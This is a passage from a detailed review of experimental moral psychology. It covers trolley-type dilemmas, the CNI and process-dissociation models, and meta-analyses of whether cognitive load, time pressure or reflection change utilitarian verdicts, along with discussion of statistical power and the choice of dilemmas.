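Baron and Goodwin think that reluctance to act should not count as an alternative to deontological judgment. "First, do no harm" is a deontological rule, and anyone who follows it will tend to do nothing when every option involves harm. Gawronski and his colleagues replied that they agree with much of this. They still want to distinguish people who never intervene from people who refuse to kill but will step in to prevent a killing, because the same change can make people more like one group and less like the other, as personal involvement did.

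A more damaging objection is that the scenarios' designers could often turn a forbidden action into a required one only by making it an act of stopping somebody else. In one scenario a surgeon must decide whether to kill a patient for his organs, and in its counterpart whether to stop another surgeon who is about to do so. The norm against killing a patient is probably much stronger than the norm requiring people to stop a colleague. Stopping a colleague also has other consequences, since he may retaliate, or may know something that the person intervening does not. So when people answer the two versions differently, they may be responding to consequences that the designers overlooked.

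The answers suggest that people often read the scenarios in unintended ways. In the first CNI study, participants approved of the action 29% of the time when both the norm and the consequences opposed it, and rejected it 32% of the time when both favoured it. Baron and Goodwin call these answers "perverse". They gave 100 people five scenarios, two of them from the CNI set, and asked which option had the better outcome and whether a moral rule favoured either. In one scenario, a student will die unless a hospital lets her out of quarantine to go home for treatment, at the risk of spreading a virus that causes stomach cramps. There, 40% gave a perverse answer by the designers' classification, but 9% did by their own view of the rules and outcomes.

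This matters because the methods add no information unless some people give perverse answers, meaning that they accept harm that does not bring a greater benefit. If everyone rejects such harm, then in process dissociation *D* is always 1 and *U* is just the proportion who approve of the standard sacrifice. Some of the people who accept such harm have probably misunderstood the case or disagree with the experimenter about it. In a 2021 response, also titled *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin argue that a trait such as psychopathy may affect how people interpret ambiguous scenarios rather than how much they care about norms or consequences.

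Gawronski's group answered that the estimates depend on differences between the versions, so a scenario can produce many perverse answers and still be useful. They added that people can conform to a norm without consciously thinking of it, so participants' own classifications are the wrong standard. This is a fair defence of *N* as a description of a pattern of answers, but a weaker defence of the name "sensitivity to moral norms", which most readers will take to mean something more. Gawronski's group conceded that the name is not ideal. They also re-examined their six original scenarios and found that one, about paying a ransom for a journalist, did not work. The norm had no effect on answers in six of eight studies and the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. Without that scenario, 23 of 24 statistical comparisons in those studies gave the same result as before.

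Ng and colleagues applied the same test to the experiments on thinking about reasons, repeating their analysis without the ransom scenario and four others in which acting means interfering with someone else's action. *N* was still higher among people who thought about reasons, but the effect was much smaller. A good part of the original effect may therefore have to do with when people think it is right to interfere with others.

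### Can researchers separate the estimates?

The CNI model puts consequences before norms, so *N* describes only those answers that consequences did not determine. Nothing in the data requires this order. If norms come first, the same percentages from the 549 participants give an *N* of about 0.41 and a *C* of about 0.45, instead of 0.56 and 0.26. The original figures therefore don't show that people care twice as much about norms as about consequences, because that ratio depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

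Comparisons between groups are safer. Gawronski's group reversed the order in their original studies and got the same statistical result in 21 of 24 comparisons. Ng and colleagues still found that thinking about reasons raised *N*, and found it again with a method that calculates all three estimates at once, although the effect was again much smaller.

Baron and Goodwin raise a statistical problem that changing the order doesn't address. The usual software treats every answer as a separate observation, although each person gives many answers and each scenario appears many times, and this can make a difference look more certain than it is. Baron and Goodwin also report that the effect of load in the 2017 studies seems to come largely from a single item. Dropping the ransom scenario solves this problem only if that item belonged to it. I therefore treat the finding that load makes people reluctant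 to act as plausible but tentative, since it comes from one set of scenarios. The effect of thinking about reasons has somewhat better support, because it appeared in three separate samples.

Quinlan and Cohen make the same objection about error-free reasoning to the CNI model as to process dissociation. Gawronski himself acknowledged, in a discussion on Minds Online, that the original set had too few dilemmas to estimate *C*, *N* and *I* for each person. Researchers could use it to compare groups, but not to find out which individuals were more sensitive to norms.

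### Accepting harm and caring about everyone equally

Even a perfect measure of *C* would capture only part of what utilitarians believe. Kahane, Everett and their colleagues have since distinguished instrumental harm, a willingness to harm some people in order to help more, from impartial beneficence, an equal concern for everyone's welfare, including that of distant strangers, even at a cost to oneself. A person can easily hold one attitude without the other. Their questionnaire measures how far people agree, for example, that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds (instrumental harm) and that we ought to give a kidney to someone who needs it (impartial beneficence).

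Separate estimates help to explain why people with high psychopathy scores approve of more sacrifices. Conway reports that such people had a lower *D*, not a higher *U*. Using the CNI model, Gawronski found that they were less sensitive to both norms and consequences and more willing to act whatever the circumstances, so they don't approve more often because they care more about the people saved.

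But neither *U* nor *C* measures impartial beneficence. In most of the dilemmas, everyone at risk is a stranger and the participant loses nothing by the sacrifice, so a person who would let five strangers die to save her brother can score as high as someone who would not. To test whether deliberation makes people more impartial, experimenters need cases in which participants must give something up to be impartial.

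*Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* includes an experiment in which 100 participants judged dilemmas where someone with a public role, such as a railway employee or a military commander, could sacrifice a family member for the greater good. People under high cognitive load chose the greater good more often than people under low load. If that choice required effort to override family feeling, high load should have made it less common. The experimenters suggest that Chinese social norms praise those who put the collective first, so participants could reach this answer intuitively. The effect also depended on the role of the person in the story, and people may expect a commander to put duty before family for reasons unrelated to impartial concern for everyone.

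## Does hurrying, distracting or slowing people change their verdicts?

The corrective model predicts that fewer people will approve of a sacrifice when they are rushed or distracted, and that more will approve when they are made to stop and think. Greene's 2008 load experiment did not show this, but it had only 82 participants. Together, the dozens of similar experiments run since then suggest that deliberation adds about three or four approvals per hundred people, though the true figure may be zero.

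### Small experiments that favoured Greene

In 2011 Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig had 67 students judge dilemmas, some under time pressure and some after a compulsory wait. They told another 80 students either to answer quickly and intuitively or to take time to deliberate. The students they pushed towards intuition gave more deontological answers, but only in personal dilemmas that divide people, such as the footbridge. Their answers to impersonal dilemmas did not differ, as Greene would expect. But small samples also produce such patterns by chance, and comparing answers across several groups of dilemmas makes a chance difference in one of them more likely.

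Other small experiments gave similar results. Denise and Robert Cummins found that people approved of fewer sacrifices when they had less time. Youssef and colleagues put some of their 65 participants through a standard stress test, which typically involves giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of an unsmiling panel. The stressed participants approved of fewer sacrifices than the others in personal dilemmas, but as many in impersonal ones.

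In 2014 Trémolière and Bonnefon tested whether cognitive load (213 participants) and time pressure (123 participants, then 204) changed people's approval of killing one person to save others, and varied the number saved. Load and time pressure lowered approval only when the death would save a handful of people. This supports Greene for the usual ratio of one to five. But it also limits his theory, because if people had to override an aversion to killing, load should have made that harder however many were saved.

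Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene tried to encourage deliberation instead of blocking it. In 2012 they gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, either before or after the moral dilemmas. In their first study, with 92 people online, those who took the test first gave more utilitarian answers.

### Larger experiments

For *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) tested 519 students in laboratories in Sweden and Austria and 583 American adults online. One group had 35 seconds to answer each dilemma. The other had to wait 35 seconds before answering and then had no time limit. Everyone judged four cases: the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem, deadly fumes that a watchman can divert from a room with three patients to a room with one, and an overloaded lifeboat that will sink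 unless someone throws an injured passenger into the sea.

In a separate load experiment, 311 Swedish students first watched a silent seven-minute video of an interview while words appeared at the bottom of the screen. The load group had to ignore the words. For 194 of the students, the researchers added a memory task. The load group kept seven-digit numbers in mind while judging the dilemmas, and the control group had easy numbers such as 112. The researchers also reworded the lifeboat dilemma for these 194 students so that the injured passenger was no longer certain to die anyway.

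| Dilemma | Time pressure | Time delay | Load | No load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% | 67% | 72% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% | 9% | 11% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% | 69% | 80% |
| Lifeboat, passenger doomed anyway | 46% | 51% | 73% | 70% |
| Lifeboat, passenger not doomed | – | – | 23% | 18% |
| All dilemmas | 48.6% | 45.3% | 46.0% | 50.7% |

Tinghög and colleagues conclude that neither time pressure nor cognitive load affects moral judgment. They found the same for gifts to charity. But one of their two experiments on dilemmas supports the conclusion about moral judgment better than the other.

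The time-pressure result is strong evidence against the corrective model. Hurried people approved of the sacrifice 3.3 points more often, the opposite of what Greene predicts. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% interval implied by the reported figures runs from about 1 point less approval under pressure to about 7 points more, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of even 3 or 4 points. In the footbridge case, where Greene would expect deliberation to matter most, hurried people were clearly more willing to push (25%, compared with 15% of unhurried people). Careless answering could explain the footbridge result, since people who guess will approve half the time, but guessing would have lowered approval in the switch case, where it rose.

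The load result is much weaker evidence. Approval was 4.7 points lower under load, as Greene would predict, but the interval runs from about 10 points lower to 1 point higher. With 311 people, the experimenters could not tell a fall this size from no change.

Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo (2020) set much tighter deadlines. In four online experiments with 2,264 people, all using personal dilemmas, they gave some participants very little time and told them to think fast, while others had to wait and were told to consider the case carefully. They found utilitarian answers even under extreme time pressure and concluded that people have utilitarian intuitions. Nobody can deliberate much in such conditions, but some participants may also be unable to take in the story. The closer their answers come to guesses, the more often they will seem to favor utilitarian choices such as pushing a man off a bridge.

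### Replications

Florian Cova and many colleagues repeated well-known studies in experimental philosophy, including two from Greene's group. They reran the 2008 load experiment with 85 people and the Cognitive Reflection Test prime with 298, more than three times as many as the original study. *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant* (Gouiran and Cova, 2024) cites this project among several that show how hard it is to replicate the effects of hindering or encouraging reflection. It also cites a 2014 paper by Paxton, Greene and a colleague, and work by McPhetres and colleagues, who ran one of the largest load experiments, with 801 people.

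The prime's failure to replicate matters more than any problem with the load experiment, because Paxton's group had reported a change in verdicts, which is the evidence needed to support the corrective model. Greene's 2008 result was a change in response times. A replication with 85 people is too small to show whether load changes verdicts, regardless of what it shows about response times.

Results opposite to Greene's prediction are no more reliable. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* reports an experiment in which load raised approval of active sacrifices, but it had only 102 participants, all Chinese students. Many small experiments point each way, so it makes more sense to combine their results than to count how many fall on each side.

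### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Rehren's combined 109 results from 14,003 participants and found a small average effect in the direction Greene predicted. The *p*-value was 0.057, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

Alina Fahrenwaldt, Jerome Olsen, Susann Fiedler and a fourth author pooled 731 results from 139 studies in *Intuitive deontology?* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*. They found that intuition favours deontological judgments, though the effect was small (odds ratio 1.18) while highly significant (*p* < 0.0001). The fourth author, posting online as rmrahal (2025), answered the title's question with "It's complicated."

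Only one review therefore found a significant effect, but the two results nearly agree when expressed as verdicts. Suppose half of the people who answer intuitively approve of a sacrifice. A yes-or-no answer then has a standard deviation of 0.5, so one review's effect of 0.06 standard deviations is a difference of 3 percentage points. In the other review, deliberation multiplies the odds of approval by 1.18, which raises approval from 50% to 54% (1.18 / 2.18).

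| | Rehren | *Intuitive deontology?* |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 68 | 139 |
| Results pooled | 109 | 731 |
| Reported effect | *g* = 0.06 | odds ratio 1.18 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.12 | 1.10 to 1.26 |
| Effect as *g* | 0.06 | about 0.09 |
| Approval after deliberation, if 50% before | 53% | 54% |
| Interval for that approval | 50% to 56% | 52% to 56% |

The two estimates are one percentage point apart, and their intervals overlap almost entirely. The change is even smaller from other baselines. If 15% of people would push the man intuitively, an odds ratio of 1.18 raises this to about 17%.

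Only one result is significant mainly because the larger review had more data and so a narrower interval. The slightly higher estimate may come from the choice of studies. Rehren included only moral judgments, such as whether an action is right or acceptable, and left out studies that asked people what they would do. This excluded the first study by Białek and De Neys, the only one of their three in which load lowered approval. A review that also counted hypothetical choices could easily reach a higher average. But it would also include some results against Greene, because the Chinese students who approved more often under load were also saying what they would do.

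Neither average describes every experiment. Rehren estimates that sampling error accounts for less than a fifth of the variation among his results, and that nearly all the rest is variation within studies. Results from the same laboratory, using the same technique, therefore often disagree. For example, when Tinghög and colleagues collected verdicts on the footbridge and lifeboat dilemmas, time pressure raised approval in one and lowered it in the other. An average near zero could therefore combine real effects in opposite directions, with the direction depending partly on the dilemma.

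Greene argued in 2008 that only personal dilemmas on which people disagree provide a fair test. Rehren found a pooled effect of 0.03 for experiments that used only personal dilemmas, and 0.05 for experiments in which people disagreed on all the personal dilemmas. Neither differed reliably from zero. He also pooled 12 process-dissociation studies, with 2,577 people in total. Deliberation raised the utilitarian tendency *U* by 0.11 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23. This is the estimate most favourable to Greene on his own terms, although carelessness can also lower *U*.

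The effect was significant in European samples (0.15) and in student samples (0.15), and Rehren knows of no version of Greene's theory that predicts either result. The two groups overlap, since researchers in Europe often test students. Comparing samples by location, type, technique, design and dilemma should also produce a few differences by chance.

### Missing studies

Both averages may be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds the expected effect. Rehren tested for this by plotting each published result against its precision. Small studies vary more by chance, so without this bias their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average. Many small studies found large effects in the direction Greene predicts, and almost none found large effects in the opposite direction.

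Rehren corrected for this gap in two ways. Trim-and-fill adds imaginary studies until the plot is symmetrical. It added 17, and the average fell from 0.06 to −0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.05. PET-PEESE estimates the effect in a study with no sampling error by extending the trend from small studies to large ones. It gave −0.11, which would mean that deliberation makes people less utilitarian. Rehren treats this estimate with caution because the method tends to overcorrect.

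Evidence beyond the shape of a plot also suggests that studies are missing. The peer-reviewed results averaged 0.08, which is statistically significant, while the 12 results from theses and other work outside journals averaged −0.05. Most of those 12 came from a few graduate students. One of them, C. J. Houston, ran four experiments with 686 people for a 2010 master's thesis at Harvard. According to its title, memory tasks and time pressure "Do Not Interfere with Utilitarian Moral Judgment". Rehren also had to leave out four published studies that reported too little detail, none of which had found a significant effect.

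A more innocent explanation for the gap is that small experiments find larger effects because they manipulate deliberation better. They often take place in a laboratory, where an experimenter can make sure that participants memorise the dots, while large ones often take place online, where participants can cheat or stop paying attention. The larger average effect in student samples than in other samples fits this explanation. But it doesn't explain why the unpublished experiments, many of them also small, found no effect.

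The odds ratio of 1.18 in *Intuitive deontology?* is best compared with Rehren's uncorrected figure. The two reviews draw on much of the same literature, and if small contrary studies are missing from the larger collection too, 1.18 is an overestimate.

### How many people an experiment needs

Most of these experiments were too small to detect an effect of the size that the reviews report. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real, which they call 80% power. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is about

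*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *g*²

Detecting an effect of *g* = 0.06 at the 5% significance level (*z* = 1.96) with 80% power (*z* = 0.84) takes about 4,400 people in each group, or 8,700 in all. If the odds ratio of 1.18 is right, about 1,900 in each group would be enough.

| Experiment | People | Smallest *g* with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Suter and Hertwig, time pressure | 67 | 0.69 |
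| Average study in Rehren's review | 195 | 0.40 |
| Tinghög and colleagues, load | 311 | 0.32 |
| Tinghög and colleagues, time pressure | 1,102 | 0.17 |
| Size needed for Rehren's average | 8,700 | 0.06 |

An effect of 0.40 would mean a rise in approval from 50% to about 69%. Even the average of 195 participants overstates the typical sample size, because a few very large studies raise the average. Half of the studies Rehren lists had about 140 participants or fewer.

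If the true effect is 0.06, a study of 195 people has a 7% chance of a significant result, compared with 5% if there were no effect. To be significant, the measured effect must be at least 0.28 in either direction, nearly five times the true size, and about one in eight significant results would be in the wrong direction. With 67 people, as in Suter and Hertwig's experiment, the measured effect must reach about 0.48. So a literature of small studies, in which journals prefer significant results, will contain some striking results that support Greene and a few that contradict him, even if deliberation has almost no effect.

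A study of 195 people that finds no significant difference shows that deliberation doesn't transform people's verdicts, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Even the time-pressure experiment by Tinghög and colleagues had only about a 17% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06. Its result is still informative because the estimated effect ran opposite to Greene's prediction, which makes a substantial effect in the direction he predicts unlikely.

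Experiments need fewer people if each participant judges dilemmas both with and without time to think, because this removes differences between people from the comparison. If answers in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, about 2,200 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06. But participants may notice what the experimenter is varying, or repeat their earlier answers to be consistent, as may happen with the two-response method.

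### Were the manipulations too weak?

Greene's defenders can argue that the experiments failed to change how much people deliberated. Gouiran and Cova suggest this may be why the effects are so hard to replicate. A weak manipulation would make the effect of deliberation look much smaller than it is. If deliberation decides the verdicts of 12 people in every 100, and a deadline stops only a third of them from deliberating, the deadline would change 4 verdicts in 100, about what the larger meta-analysis found.

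Many experimenters include a manipulation check, a separate measure of whether their technique worked. Of Rehren's 109 results, 58 came from studies with such a check, and the check succeeded in 56 of these. The average effect in studies that passed was 0.11 (interval 0.01 to 0.21), or about 5 percentage points from a baseline of 50%. This is significant and nearly twice the overall average, so it gives the defence some support. But it didn't differ reliably from the average in the other studies, and Rehren did not correct it separately for missing studies.

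Passing a manipulation check is often weak evidence that people deliberated less. The most common check compares response times, but people who have to answer within a few seconds will answer faster than people who have to wait, whether or not they deliberate less. Checks on cognitive load often show only that people found a complicated pattern harder to remember than a simple one.

In a separate experiment, Tinghög and colleagues used a better check for time pressure. They asked participants to imagine drawing a jellybean from one of two bowls and winning five euros if it was coloured. One bowl held 100 beans, 9 of them coloured, and the other held 10 beans, 1 of them coloured. The small bowl offers a better chance of winning (10% against 9%), but people who don't stop to think may prefer the large one because it contains more coloured beans. Among people who had to choose within 7 seconds,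 34% picked the large bowl, compared with 18% of those who had to wait 20 seconds. So time limits can change answers by 16 percentage points on a problem that has a right answer.

The same check doesn't fully carry over to the dilemmas, because participants had 35 seconds for those. The switch dilemma in the experiment is about 110 words long and takes most people nearly half a minute to read, so hurried participants probably had only a few seconds left to think. The percentages also imply that about 4% of them gave no answer in time, so the deadline excluded few slow thinkers, whereas a shorter one might have excluded many.

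If weak manipulations were hiding a large effect, stronger ones should reveal more of it. Methodologists recommend combining techniques, such as a deadline and an instruction to answer intuitively, because their effects should add up. Rehren found that studies which did this had an average effect of −0.09, meaning that people encouraged to deliberate were slightly less utilitarian. This is the best argument against the defence that the manipulations were too weak, but the average comes from only 16 results, and four of the studies are by Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo, so a flaw common to their experiments could account for much of it.

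Instructions to think carefully should also have worked well if participants were trying to please the experimenter, since many would guess that careful thought was meant to change their answers. But on average, instructions and primes had no significant effect. Ng and colleagues found that thinking about reasons lowered approval of the standard sacrifice by two points, a change nearly as large as the average effect in Rehren's review but in the opposite direction.

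The depletion studies came closest to what Greene would predict. Rehren lists ten, with about 1,000 participants in total, which used lost sleep, stress, anxiety, tiring tasks and, in one case, hard cycling. Their average effect was larger than that of the load or induction studies, though not reliably larger than that of time limits. But depletion also affects mood, and a stronger aversion to killing would lower approval too, as less deliberation would.

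Rehren considers whether other techniques might do better. People tend to approve of more sacrifices when they read a dilemma in a foreign language, and some psychologists have inferred that the extra effort makes them deliberate. Later studies suggest that a foreign language instead makes the story feel more distant and less emotional. Researchers have also manipulated mood, on the theory that sad people analyse more carefully and happy people rely on intuition. Rehren knows of only two such studies with sacrificial dilemmas, though he did not search for others, and neither clearly supports Greene.

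He also points out that the defence undercuts Greene's supporting evidence, because if the manipulations don't work, the experiments that favoured Greene are as uninformative as the ones that did not. Greene's theory then loses what was supposed to be its causal evidence about deliberation. This is right, but it leaves Greene no worse off than if there had been no experiments. The theory would then depend on patients with brain damage and on the finding that good reasoners tend to approve of sacrifices, neither of which shows what happens when an ordinary person thinks for longer.

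### What a rise in approval would mean

Even if deliberation makes people approve of the sacrifice slightly more often, it may not make them more utilitarian. Most experimenters ask whether it is acceptable or permissible to sacrifice one person to save five. A utilitarian thinks it is required, and that letting the five die is wrong. Someone who decides after reflection that pushing the man would be permissible, but that refusing would be fine too, has become more tolerant without becoming more utilitarian.

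Gouiran and Cova argue that this explains why good reasoners approve of more sacrifices. They cite a 2015 study by Royzman and colleagues, in which people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to call the sacrifice permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29 in two studies), but no more likely to call it both permissible and required (−0.03 and −0.13). To test whether reflective people are more lenient in general, Gouiran and Cova wrote short stories about minor wrongdoing, with no competing considerations for a careful thinker to discover. Among 455 people in one sample and 428 in another, those with a more reflective style judged the wrongdoers less harshly, and this leniency statistically accounted for the link between reflection and approval of the sacrifice.

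These are again comparisons between people, so they don't show that reflection would make anybody more lenient. Experimenters could test that by hurrying some participants, slowing others, and asking everyone whether the sacrifice is permissible and whether it is required. If deliberation makes people more utilitarian, more of them should say that the sacrifice is required. If it only makes them more tolerant, more should call it permissible, and they should also judge petty wrongdoers less harshly.

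## How the choice of dilemmas shapes the findings

Results in Rehren's meta-analysis often conflict even within one study, perhaps because hurrying or distracting people changes their verdicts on some dilemmas but not others. If so, an experiment's result depends partly on which dilemmas it used.

### Dilemmas are a sample too

An experimenter who gives four dilemmas to 300 people is sampling both people and dilemmas. She wants to draw conclusions about people in general, so she uses a statistical test that allows for differences between people. She also wants to draw conclusions about moral dilemmas in general, but she has only four. If she averages each person's answers and compares groups of people, her test doesn't account for how the results might differ with other dilemmas.

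Suppose that cognitive load changes approval by a different amount in each dilemma, and that these amounts have a standard deviation of τ across all the dilemmas she might have used. Her estimate of the average effect will typically miss the truth by about

√(τ²/*m* + *s*²)

where *m* is the number of dilemmas and *s* is the error that comes from testing a limited number of people. Recruiting more people shrinks *s* but not τ²/*m*. Imagine that load has no effect on average, but raises approval in some dilemmas and lowers it in others, with τ at 10 percentage points. With four dilemmas, her estimate will typically be off by 5 points however many people she tests. If *s* is 2 points, a test that ignores the differences between dilemmas will report a significant effect about 47% of the time, when it should do so 5% of the time.

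The remedy is a model with random effects for dilemmas as well as for people. In a simple version, for an experiment in which each person judges every dilemma either with load or without it,

log-odds of approval = *a* + *bL* + *p* + *d* + *eL*

where *L* is 1 under load and 0 otherwise. The term *p* is how readily this person approves of sacrifices, *d* is how acceptable people find this dilemma, and *e* is how much more or less load matters in this dilemma than in the average one. Calling these effects random means that the model treats the people and dilemmas as draws from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. The important term is *e*. If the experimenter leaves it out, she can still be far too confident about *b*, the average effect of load.

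A random-effects model can't make up for a shortage of dilemmas, because four are too few to estimate well how much the effect varies between dilemmas (τ). The model also assumes that the dilemmas resemble a random draw from some population. Psychologists mostly reuse or adapt a few well-known stories, so even a good analysis only supports conclusions about stories like those.

### Four dilemmas under load

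In the first of their three studies, Białek and De Neys found that people who had to remember a difficult dot pattern approved of fewer sacrifices. The table shows approval of the usual sacrifices, in which one person dies to save five, and the change in approval in the two later studies, which used the same four dilemmas.

| Dilemma | Study 1, easy pattern | Study 1, difficult pattern | Change in Study 1 | Change in Study 2 | Change in Study 3 |
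|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 84% | 63% | −21 | +9 | +1 |
| Trolley | 86% | 86% | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| Hospital | 80% | 78% | −2 | +25 | −5 |
| Cave | 93% | 68% | −25 | +16 | +8 |
| Average | 87% | 74% | −13 | +11 | +2 |

In Study 1, the whole effect came from the plane and cave dilemmas. A test across participants, including those who did badly on the memory task, gave a *p*-value of 0.005. When Białek and De Neys instead tested the averages for each dilemma, the *p*-value was 0.075, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

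Even that test was generous in one respect, since it treated the averages with the easy and difficult patterns as if they came from eight different dilemmas, when there were only four. Comparing the two averages within each dilemma gives an average fall of 12 points, with a 95% interval from 32 points lower to 8 points higher (*p* = 0.16). Load may still have had an effect in Study 1, but four dilemmas can't show whether it would lower approval in a fifth.

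In the later studies, approval in both the plane and the cave dilemmas went up under load, which counts against the idea that load lowers approval only in dilemmas like these. The question may have made a difference, since Study 1 asked whether participants would carry out the sacrifice and Study 2 asked whether it was acceptable.

Chance may also be enough to explain these results. In Study 1, only about 55 people with the easy pattern and 40 with the difficult one judged each dilemma in its usual form, so a change of up to about 16 points in a single dilemma could easily be due to chance. People with the difficult pattern may also have been confused by the plane dilemma, since they were more willing to crash the missile into the larger group to save the smaller one (24%, compared with 10%), which no moral theory recommends.

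### Features that change verdicts

Dilemmas differ in many ways besides the number of deaths. Klenk (2021), in *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, reviewed 53 articles and identified 36 factors that change people's verdicts without changing which answer counts as utilitarian. Some, such as alcohol or stress, affect the person judging. Many others are features of the story, and the following table gives examples of the main ones.

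| Feature | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Action or omission | You divert the trolley | You let a friend divert it |
| Personal force | A driver swerves into an old woman | He swerves into a scaffold, which falls and kills her |
| Number saved | One dies to save five | One dies to save thousands |
| Whether the victim would die anyway | The injured passenger is already doomed | He would have survived |
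| Self-interest | You are among the people saved | You are in no danger |
| Wording | Would you push the man? | Is it acceptable to push the man? |
| Plausibility | A switch diverts a trolley | A man's body stops a trolley |

A standard set of dilemmas varies several features at once. In the footbridge case, the man is safe until someone pushes him, and the person pushing is in no danger. In the crying baby dilemma, the baby will die whatever the parent does, and the parent will die too unless she acts. Greene's group counted both as personal dilemmas. If cognitive load changed verdicts on one but not the other, a researcher could explain the difference in several ways.

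Standard dilemmas also require people to act in order to give the utilitarian answer, a problem that the CNI model tries to address. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, experimenters rewrote the four dilemmas from Białek and De Neys so that a friend was about to carry out the sacrifice and the participant could stop him. With an easy memory task, 75% of answers let the friend go ahead, but only 57% favoured the sacrifice when participants had to act themselves. A difficult task raised the 57% to 71% but did not significantly change the 75%. The original dilemmas therefore showed the opposite of what Greene predicts, while the rewritten ones showed no significant effect of load.

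The comparison with Białek and De Neys also suggests that the choice of dilemmas doesn't explain every difference in the findings. Both studies used the same four stories and the same kind of dot pattern, and asked participants what they would do. Yet cognitive load lowered approval by 13 points in one experiment and raised it by 14 in the other. One group of participants was recruited online and the other consisted of Chinese students, but chance remains a good explanation for at least part of the gap.

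The second experiment in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* has a different flaw. Load made people more willing to sacrifice a relative when they imagined being a railway employee or a hospital guard, but not a military commander or an expedition leader. The experimenters attributed this to the roles. But each role appeared in only one of the four stories. The railway employee always faced a trolley and the expedition leader always faced a flooding cave, so any other difference between the stories could equally explain the result. To separate role from story, the experimenters would have needed to put each role in several stories.

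The effect of personal force on moral judgment is hard to isolate. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (2020) uses an example involving a driver and a scaffold, in which an old woman dies in both versions and only the manner of her death changes. When such a change lowers approval of the action, people may have become more averse to the harm, less moved by the lives saved, or both.

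*Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* reports that people were more willing to act when more lives were at stake, in both the trolley and the footbridge cases. Trémolière and Bonnefon found that the number of people saved can also determine whether cognitive load lowers approval of acting.

Whether the victim would die anyway can matter even more. When Tinghög and colleagues reworded the lifeboat dilemma so that the injured passenger was no longer certain to die, approval among students who were not under cognitive load was 52 points lower, a far larger difference than load could plausibly cause.

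Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In their first study, Białek and De Neys asked participants whether they would carry out the sacrifice, and with the easy dot pattern they said yes 87% of the time. In the second study, participants were asked whether the sacrifice was acceptable, and with the same pattern they said yes 61% of the time. The studies tested different people, so the wording may not explain the whole difference, but Klenk found that the same choice of question affected answers in other studies. Plausibility is harder to measure, but people who doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley have a utilitarian reason not to push him.

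Researchers can reduce the problem by writing dilemmas more carefully. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised 46 dilemmas from the literature so that they varied systematically in personal force, intention, who benefits, and whether the death was avoidable. They also controlled the length, style and form of the question. People's judgments depended on all four features and on how they combined, so experimenters need dilemmas that cover the combinations, because they can't measure each feature's effect separately and subtract it.

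### How much to trust Klenk's figures

Klenk's average effect across all factors was *g* = 0.40, or 0.36 without nine outlying studies. Personal force had an effect of 1.27 in four studies with 663 people. Only two factors had larger effects, and each was tested in a single study with fewer than 25 people. Whether the victim's death was avoidable had an effect of 0.75, but this was also tested in only one study, which had 113 people.

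These figures aren't precise enough to rank the factors. Klenk estimates the whole difference between switch-type and footbridge-type cases at 0.40. Personal force is only one of the things that distinguish those cases, so an effect of 1.27 for personal force alone is hard to reconcile with that estimate.

The estimates for deliberation are probably too high. Klenk gives 0.34 for cognitive load and 0.35 for time pressure, both in the direction Greene predicts, and concludes that the results support Greene's theory. Rehren's average was 0.06. Klenk collected only peer-reviewed studies, left out those with a failed manipulation check, and found clear signs that small studies with contrary results were missing. Nearly all the effects in the articles were significant, so researchers may also have tested other factors without reporting them. Klenk also treats time delay inconsistently, counting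 it as raising approval in the test of Greene's prediction about deliberation but as lowering approval in the table of effects.

Klenk's review is more useful as evidence that effects depend on the dilemma. Only 16 of the 53 articles reported that a factor changed verdicts generally. In another 21, the factor mattered only for personal dilemmas, and the remaining 16 tested only personal dilemmas. Klenk also describes an attempt by Chan and colleagues to replicate the finding that people approve of more sacrifices when the dilemma is in a foreign language. They found the effect in a few dilemmas, and the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas didn't explain which ones.

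### When one answer is always the intuitive one

In *On the Wrong Track*, Kahane (2012) argues that the standard dilemmas have a more basic flaw. Greene's group compared approving of pushing the man, which most people find counterintuitive, with refusing to push him, which most people find obvious. Any difference between the two judgments could come from their content (utilitarian or deontological) or from how intuitive they are. To separate these explanations, researchers also need cases in which the utilitarian answer is the obvious one.

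| | Intuitive | Counterintuitive |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Lying to prevent a murder | Pushing the man off the footbridge |
| Deontological | Refusing to push him | Refusing to lie, even to prevent a murder |

Kahane's point also applies to the difficulty of the dilemmas. It takes no effort to see that we should give a painkiller to someone in agony, though the reason is utilitarian. It takes some effort to decide whether to break a promise to a friend and lie twice in order to keep three promises to a daughter, though the considerations are deontological. A researcher who compared only these two questions might conclude that deontological judgment requires deliberation.

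His group tested this with brain scans. They first asked 18 people for their unreflective verdicts on a set of dilemmas, and counted a verdict as intuitive if at least 13 of them gave it. A separate group then judged the dilemmas in a scanner. Refusing to lie even to prevent harm and approving of pushing the man were accompanied by very similar patterns of brain activity, although the first verdict is deontological and the second utilitarian. The intuitiveness of a verdict explained almost all the differences in brain activity that Greene would have attributed to its content.

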